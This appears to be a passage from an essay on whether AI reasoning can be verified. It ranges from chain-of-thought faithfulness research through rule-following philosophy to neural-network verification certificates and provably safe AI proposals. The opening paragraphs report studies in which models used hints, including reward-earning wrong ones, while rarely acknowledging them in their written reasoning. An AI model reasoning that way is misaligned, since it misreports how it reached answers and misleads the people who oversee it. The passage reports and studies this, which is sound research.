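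Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent. In the rest, the model argued for the hinted answer as if it had worked that answer out from the question. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left out the hint, at about 2,060 tokens against 1,440, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

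In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

A kernel could check that each written step follows from the ones before it, but this would not show whether the argument affected the model's choice of answer.

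Models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. Later in 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the hints harder, so that a model had to do some calculation to use them. The calculation then usually appeared in the chain of thought. Written reasoning is better evidence when a model needs it to do the task, but models need it less as they become able to do more of the work without writing it down.

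### Stating a rule and applying it

It might seem that a model could be made to follow rules by putting the rules in its instructions. Lewis Carroll published the classic objection in 1895, in a short dialogue called "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

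The Tortoise asks why he should accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees to add this as premise C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles points out that if A, B and C are all true, Z must be true. The Tortoise adds that as premise D, and so on forever.

Adding premises never gets them to Z, because somebody eventually has to draw the conclusion. Łukasiewicz kept detachment as a rule for the same reason.

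In a kernel, `celarent` is code that the processor runs. In a model's instructions, the sentence "from 'no M is P' and 'every S is M', infer 'no S is P'" is more text, like the Tortoise's premise C, and something in the weights has to apply it. Instructions can improve a model's answers a good deal, but they can't supply the ability to apply instructions. If that ability is unreliable, telling the model to follow the rule carefully doesn't solve the problem, because the model has to apply that instruction too.

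### Fodor and Pylyshyn against Smolensky

In the late 1980s, researchers disputed whether a network can apply rules at all. In "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Likewise, anyone who can infer that John went to the shop from "John and Mary went" and from "John, Mary, Susan and Sally went" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went".

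A system that stores sentences as structures with parts, and has rules that operate on those parts, is automatically systematic. For example, its rule for "and" works on a list of any length. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be trained to behave systematically, but argued that it could equally be trained not to, so the network design doesn't explain why minds are systematic. They added that a network with structured symbols and rules would only be another way of building a machine that manipulates symbols.

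Vargas Guzmán and colleagues found networks that handled long chains but failed on parts of them, which is almost exactly the gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought no mind would have. Modern language models are a harder case for Fodor and Pylyshyn, because a model that gets 99 percent of syllogisms right behaves almost systematically, although its design did not guarantee this. Almost systematic behaviour may be enough for someone explaining the human mind, since people make mistakes too, but certification requires the guarantee.

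Paul Smolensky replied that networks can represent structure without storing the parts separately. A simplified version of his method uses one number for each word. If "fish" is 5 and "mammal" is 3, the network stores the sentence "no fish is a mammal" as subject plus predicate, which is 8, and subject minus predicate, which is 2. Half the sum of 8 and 2 gives back the subject, 5, and half their difference gives back the predicate, 3.

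Changing the sign of the second number gives 8 and −2. Half of 8 + (−2) is 3 and half of 8 − (−2) is 5, so the pair now stands for "no mammal is a fish". The sign change performs Aristotle's conversion without splitting the sentence into its parts. Real networks use long lists of numbers instead of single ones, but the principle is the same.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of such a sentence aren't really there. Neither 8 nor 2 is the number for "fish", so "fish" can't cause the next step. This objection may matter to a theory of the mind, but it matters less for checking, because a few lines of algebra prove that changing the sign swaps any subject and predicate.

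The proof is easy because a person chose the code. Nobody chooses the code in a trained network, so researchers have to discover it from the outside, as Kim and colleagues and Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to do. Smolensky also expected that rules would usually describe a trained network only approximately, somewhat as Newton's laws describe motion. The overlap between truth and validity in Qwen may be an example of such an approximation. A kernel cannot use an approximate rule, because a single exception may be enough to let it prove a falsehood.

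### Which rule is it following?

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a doubt about whether an error-free record so far with the syllogism Barbara, or anything else, could make Barbara the rule a network follows. His example is addition. If someone has never added numbers as large as 57, all their past answers fit "plus", but they also fit "quus", a function that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asks what makes 125, rather than 5, the right way for them to go on when they add 68 and 57.

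Kripke's puzzle resembles Goodman's about "grue" emeralds, but Goodman asked which prediction the evidence supports, while Kripke asked what fact about a person makes it true that they meant plus all along. One reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and an answer counts as a mistake only if something other than the disposition sets the standard.

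Researchers can examine a learned model's weights as well as its past behaviour. The weights determine what the model will compute for every possible input, including ones nobody has tried, so examining them could in principle rule out a hidden "quus", a rule that matches the intended one on every case tried so far but differs on others. Researchers try to do this for limited properties with proofs about the weights. Kripke's objection still applies, though. If the model gets its ten-thousandth syllogism wrong, people call the answer wrong because they already have Barbara in mind, but the weights don't determine whether the model applied Barbara badly or applied some other rule perfectly.

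A defender of learned models can reply that a kernel is in the same position, since none of the changing voltages in its processor is labeled "Celarent" either. Kripke himself made this point about machines, arguing that a machine can break down and that what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer intended.

The reply is correct as philosophy. If Kripke's doubt shows that language models don't follow rules, it shows the same about kernels, and perhaps about logicians. But that doesn't give people equally good reasons to trust models and kernels, because a kernel's designers specify what each step should do before it runs. When a counter in Lean's runtime overflowed and let through a proof of `False`, the developers compared what the machine did with what the code was supposed to do and fixed the bug, without having to debate whether the machine had been following some other rule.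 Candle's developers made that comparison in advance, with a proof. For a language model, people can usually say which final answers are right, but they have no agreed account of what the numbers in layer 30 should be.

If a model writes out a derivation in Lean, a kernel can check it and a second kernel can recheck it, whether the model's weights follow the syllogism Barbara, suppress repeated terms or do something nobody has yet described. If the model only answers "valid", a kernel has nothing to check, and asking another model only adds an opinion, possibly with the same bias towards believable conclusions.

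## Can a neural network itself be given a checkable proof?

People can prove things about a neural network even when its answers come without derivations. Its weights stay fixed after training, so the network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. People can therefore prove claims about its outputs, such as "this number never exceeds 1", even though the network contains no explicit rules of inference. So far, such proofs cover fairly small networks and properties expressible as inequalities.

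### A proof about two units

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. For example, ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Here is a network with two ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The claim is that f(x) is at most 1 whenever x is between 0 and 2. Trying a few values supports this, since f(0.5) = 0.5 and f(1.7) = 1.7 − 0.7 = 1, but there are infinitely many values to try. Bounding each term separately shows only that f(x) is at most 2, since ReLU(x) is at most 2 and ReLU(x − 1) is at least 0. This bound is too loose because the two extremes never occur at the same x.

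We can prove that f(x) is at most 1 for every x between 0 and 2 by splitting into cases. Suppose f(x) is greater than 1 for some x in that range. Since x is not negative, ReLU(x) = x.

- If x is at least 1, then ReLU(x − 1) = x − 1. So f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1, which is not greater than 1.
- If x is less than 1, then ReLU(x − 1) = 0. So f(x) = x, which is less than 1.

Every x falls into one of the two cases, and both contradict the assumption, so the claim is true.

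### Farkas certificates

A verifier, a program that proves such claims automatically, uses the same method on larger networks. Within each case, every ReLU becomes a simple linear equation. Write *a* for ReLU(x), *b* for ReLU(x − 1) and *y* for the output. When x is at least 1, the equations are:

1. *y* = *a* − *b*
2. *a* = x
3. *b* = x − 1

Multiplying the three equations by 1, 1 and −1 and adding the results gives *y* = 1, which contradicts the assumption that *y* is greater than 1. When *x* is less than 1, equation 3 becomes *b* = 0. The same multipliers then give *y* = *x*, which is also a contradiction.

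The list of multipliers (1, 1, −1) is a certificate. Finding the right multipliers for thousands of equations takes a sophisticated program, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and a comparison with the bounds. Farkas' lemma guarantees that a suitable list exists whenever linear equations, with upper and lower bounds on the variables, have no solution.

The complete proof is a tree. Each branching point splits one ReLU into its two cases, and each branch ends in a list of multipliers that refutes its case. The tree may also include lemmas about bounds. In the small network, the first ReLU needs no split because x is at least 0. If a claim is false, the certificate is much simpler, because it needs only one input that violates the claim.

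### Proofs from Marabou

Verifiers need checking because they are complicated and usually calculate with rounded numbers, so they can wrongly report that no bad input exists. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues made the verifier Marabou record a proof tree as it searched. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding mid-air collisions, each with six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs.

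They checked four properties of each network, and in 113 of the 180 cases Marabou reported that no violation existed. The 113 proofs had over 1.46 million end points in total, and the checker rejected the multipliers at only 77 of them. A more precise solver confirmed Marabou's conclusion at all 77, taking under 20 seconds for each. Recording the proofs made Marabou 5.7 percent slower on average.

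With 300 ReLUs, there could be 2<sup>300</sup> cases. Marabou's proofs averaged only about 13,000 end points because tighter bounds settle many ReLUs without a split.

The proofs were still large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) shortened them by removing unneeded lemmas that Marabou had recorded. The table gives averages for five of their six sets of tests, with proof size measured in lists of multipliers.

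| Network's task | ReLUs | Lists per proof, before and after | Checking time, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a robot | 32 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 s → 0.11 s |
| Classifying sentences | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s |
| Certifying control systems | 65 to 198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 s → 2.6 s |
| Avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu) | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 s → 7.8 s |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s |

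For the digit network, checking an original proof took 27 minutes on average, longer than the 21 minutes it took to find one. Shortening the proofs made checking faster than finding, as it usually is. The averages leave out the hardest problems. Before the proofs were shortened, 57 of the 180 collision-avoidance problems ran out of memory at 16 GB, and 81 of the 189 digit problems ran past five hours.

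### Who checks the checker?

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that also rounds its numbers. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe a replacement that calculates exactly. They wrote it in Imandra, a system that can both run code and prove things about it. They proved that if the new checker accepts the multipliers at the end of a branch, the equations and bounds there have no solution. They also proved that splitting a ReLU covers every possibility and that each of Marabou's eight rules for tightening bounds is sound.

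They left for later work the task of combining these results into a proof that the claim about the network is true whenever the checker accepts a whole tree. Until somebody proves this, a mistake in how the checker moves through the tree could still let a bad proof pass.

The extra assurance made checking much slower. On 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, the C++ checker averaged about 0.05 seconds and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Networks from that benchmark have only two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs. At the same ratio, the Imandra checker would take about six days to check a shortened proof for the digit network. Desmartin and colleagues think much of the gap comes from data structures they chose to make the proofs easier, so a faster version may be possible.

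A compromise is to use an independent checker that nobody has verified. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier built on Marabou that writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format. Carcara, a much smaller program by other developers, can then check them with exact arithmetic. Over 99 percent of the proofs passed. PICID gave one wrong answer, and the proof for that answer marked the steps that might have caused the error. But the proofs don't cover the stage in which Marabou simplifies the problem before searching, so a bug there could go unnoticed.

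### How large can the network be?

Verifiers that don't have to produce such proofs attempt much larger networks. They compete every year in VNN-COMP, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition. The largest network in the 2025 tasks was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The largest network with checkable proofs in the table, the digit network, has about 575,000 weights.

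The difficulty depends on the range of inputs as well as the number of weights. Some VGG-16 tasks involved checking whether changing a single pixel could change the classification, while others allowed small changes to all 150,528 numbers that make up the image.

Transformers, the design behind language models, are harder to verify. The competition's two image-classifying transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers, and they classified about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with 14 billion weights is about 200,000 times as large.

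The competition's scoring shows why proofs would be useful. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, but the organisers usually didn't know the right answer in advance. When verifiers disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to produce an input that caused it. If it couldn't, the organisers accepted the verdict that the property held. They could therefore accept that verdict wrongly if no competitor found an input that violated the property.

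Long proofs may be unavoidable. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. An input that violates a property is a short certificate that the property fails. If there were always a short certificate that a property holds, NP would equal coNP, which most specialists doubt. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of case splits grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs in the worst case. It proposes proving the property for a simplified network, then proving separately that the simplification is safe. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) reduces the size of individual certificates, since with *d* variables at most *d* + 1 constraints need a nonzero multiplier. This doesn't limit how many cases need a certificate.

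Even a correct proof usually describes a network that calculates exactly, but a real network rounds at every step. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited rounding errors to find inputs misclassified by networks that a verifier had certified as robust.

### Can anyone state "reasons correctly" or "is honest"?

A proof needs a formal statement of what it proves. A limit on a collision-avoidance network's output is easy to state formally. For example, a certain score must stay below a given number whenever the other aircraft is within a given range of distances and speeds. Even so, Desmartin and colleagues list missing specifications among the field's main challenges.

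People can formalise some narrow versions of "reasons correctly". Suppose a model receives syllogisms in one fixed wording, with single letters as terms, and must answer "valid" for exactly the 24 valid forms. There are 256 forms and 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 ways to choose three different letters in order. That makes about 4 million prompts, few enough to run the model on all of them. But the result would not show whether the model judges arguments in ordinary English correctly. A specification that covered those would need a formal account of which English texts express which arguments, and nobody has one.

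Honesty is harder still. Roughly, a model is honest if it doesn't assert what it takes to be false. A formal version would have to use the model's words and weights to define what it asserts and what it takes to be true. What it takes to be true could perhaps be defined by a truth direction like the one Bertolazzi and colleagues found in Qwen. But a proof that the model's answers always agree with that direction would prove honesty only if the direction captured what the model takes to be true. That is a hypothesis about the model, and it would have to be tested by experiment rather than checked by a kernel.

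In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level under strict definitions of those terms. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and it reasons at human level if it always matches or exceeds human ability.

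An example modeled on Turing's halting problem shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose a program asks an AI whether the program will stop. If the AI answers "yes", the program runs forever. If it answers "no" or declines to answer, the program stops. Either answer would be false, so an accurate AI must decline. Anyone who trusts the AI to be accurate can work this out and conclude that the program stops, which the AI could not say. The example is artificial, and the definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that one such case violates it. The theorem gives little reason to expect trouble with ordinary questions, but it shows that a plausible list of formal requirements can be impossible to meet.

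The computation needed for verification would remain a problem even if everyone agreed on a definition of honesty. Many of the competition's tasks concern small changes to one image, while a proof of honesty would have to cover every conversation a model might have.

### Proposals for provably safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that the only way to control AI that is more capable than people is to require proofs before anyone runs it. Their plan builds on *proof-carrying code*, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a safety policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They would extend this to hardware that refuses to run anything without the required proof. No AI, however capable, can prove a false statement in a sound system. Because neural networks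 are so large, Tegmark and Omohundro suggested using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
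- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The proof does not have to rule out harm completely. It could show, for example, that the probability of a certain accident is below one in a million.

Critics object that such a proof depends on the world model, which nobody can prove. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 4 metres per second and starts braking 5 metres from a wall. If its brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second, a kernel can certify that it stops after 4 metres. On a wet floor the brakes may be only half as effective. The robot then needs 8 metres and hits the wall, even though the proof is valid, because the premise about its brakes was false.

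Some existing verification tasks have the same weakness. One task in the 2025 competition is to prove that a controller keeps a drone stable, but the task models the drone with a small network trained to approximate its motion. In another, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using images generated by a network. A proof would cover the images this network can generate, which may differ from what a real camera records.

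Defenders can reply that engineers always rely on models and can allow for errors in them. If the robot starts braking 9 metres from the wall, one proof can cover every braking strength between that on the wet floor and that on the dry floor. The robot can also measure its braking as it drives and slow down if the result falls outside that range. The remaining assumption is then explicit and testable.

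This reply works well for brakes, where a few measurements describe what matters, but it is much weaker for an AI that designs molecules or advises people, because no comparable model of cells or human behaviour exists. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that some proposals would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Another reply is to prove things only about software and computers, which people design and can describe much more precisely than a cell. Even these descriptions can leave something out, as Rowhammer attacks on memory chips show. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety. He adds that building only such tools, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive.

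Writing proofs takes much less human labour than it did when these proposals appeared, as Claude's proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of con-leche's correctness show. This weakens the objection that verification is too laborious. But easier proof writing doesn't provide a specification of honesty or a model of the physical world.

Researchers are also bringing neural networks into proof assistants. *TorchLean* (2026) describes networks in Lean, treats outside verifiers as untrusted, and uses a small checker to check the bounds and certificates they produce. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) combines claims about a network with proofs about the physical system it controls. It leaves for future work importing the network verifier's own proofs, which would let a proof assistant such as Isabelle check the whole argument.

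For transformers, *BlockCert* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee. It extracts part of a transformer as explicit code and issues a certificate of how closely this copy matches the original on a chosen set of data. Anyone can recheck the certificate automatically, but the certificate doesn't guarantee how closely the copy will match the original on a new prompt.
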